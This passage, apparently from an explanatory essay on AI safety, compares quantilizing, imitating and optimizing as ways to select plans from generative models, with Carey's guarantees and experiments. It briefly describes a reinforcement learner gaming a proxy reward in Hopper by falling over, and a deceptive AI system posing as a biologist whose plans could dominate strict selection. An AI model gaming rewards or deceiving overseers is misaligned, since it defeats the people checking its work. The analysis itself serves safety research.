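Carey compares the guarantees of quantilizing, imitating and optimizing. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution has an expected loss of up to k/q, where k is the base distribution's average hidden cost, while an imitator's expected loss is only k. Suppose an excellent plan is worth V more than an ordinary one, and excellent plans make up a fraction m of the base distribution. With q = m, the quantilizer has the better guarantee only if m × V, the amount excellent plans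 add to the base distribution's average value, is larger than k.

If an excellent plan is worth an extra $500,000 and the average hidden cost is still $10, m × V is $50 among people's plans, so quantilizing has the better guarantee. In the model, m × V is $2.50, so simply imitating has the better guarantee. With these numbers, the thinned tail removes the case for selecting at all, unless developers have reason to think the score doesn't favour hazardous plans.

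The guarantee also assumes that the score misses only harms. If a plan can have up to c of benefit that the score misses, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, because unscored benefits in the discarded plans can offset harms in the selected ones and make the average look acceptable. With q = 0.000005, unscored benefits of up to $10 per plan lower the guarantee by another $2 million. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If harms are limited and benefits aren't, either full optimization or imitation is best. A score can easily overstate or understate the value of research, so research may not fit the case in which quantilizing is optimal.

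Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, each with a proxy reward that led a reinforcement learner to do badly on the true reward. In Hopper, where the agent controls a hopping robot, the proxy rewarded leaning forward, which the robot could do by falling over. Quantilizers beat the reinforcement learners on all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theory predicted the best results in pinball, the only task where its guarantee applied.

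These quantilizers learned by imitating the best demonstrations, and strict selection leaves few to imitate. The pinball dataset had 380 games, so q = 0.01 would keep about four. At q = 0.000005, keeping one demonstration would require a dataset of 200,000.

### Whether a generative model makes a useful base

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing adds little to a generative model. Selecting for more capability weakens the guarantee. The gain in bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so the last 4.3 bits in the research example required about 570,000 extra samples. The post suggests that training a larger model for longer would probably be a better use of the computing power.

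It also warns that strict selection can reach outputs that aren't human, such as plans from a deceptive AI system playing a brilliant biologist. If one in 10 million of the model's plans came from such a character and those plans all scored at the top, they would make up 0.1% of the selection at q = 0.0001 and 2% at q = 0.000005.

A reply to the post argues that quantilizers are instead meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, in cases where the training data are safe and the task needs little filtering. It also suggests training a second model on the selected outputs to avoid repeating the search each time. This would save computing power later, but at q = 0.000005, collecting 1,000 selected plans for training would still take 200 million samples. The second model would also have the same ceiling of 200,000 on hidden cost.

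Prompting also weakens the guarantee. RyanCarey (2021, *RyanCarey's Shortform*) points out that a prompted language model behaves like a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would write that prompt, which is usually tiny. If one human text in a million begins like the prompt, the prompt alone can make a continuation a million times as common as it is in all human writing. Quantilizing the prompted model's outputs at q = 0.000005 raises that ceiling to 200 billion times. This is less worrying if the people who write such texts are trustworthy, because their writing can then serve as the base distribution instead of everyone's.

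### Tasks beyond the human range

The most serious limit on this approach is that some of the most valuable tasks may need work that people never produce. A quantilizer is trustworthy because it does things that people do fairly often, which doesn't include curing a disease that has defeated every researcher. If people would propose the cure once in a trillion plans, selecting it reliably would mean letting the quantilizer make a plan a trillion times more likely than it is among people. A bound that loose guarantees nothing useful. This problem would exist even with an intact tail, but thinning makes it worse.

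For some tasks, however, a mild gain is enough. Matching the best tenth of people's plans requires q = 0.1, which puts the ceiling on expected hidden cost at 10 times the model's average. A model's errors on such common plans are probably small, and even if it produced them half as often as people do, the ceiling would rise only to 20 times. For a thousand experiments chosen this way, the total expected hidden cost would then be at most 20 times the model's average for a thousand experiments, as long as the costs were independent.

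A good hunch can also replace some of the selection. If the excellent plans all lie in one of 20 directions that are equally likely under the model, naming that direction supplies the missing 4.3 bits and brings the number of samples back to about 30,000. The ceiling on hidden harm falls back to 10,000 times that of the model's plans in that direction.

Mild selection therefore suits work in which many good attempts add up, such as screening compounds or checking whether published experiments replicate. It is much less suited to proving an open conjecture, because a thousand proofs of easier theorems may not help prove it.
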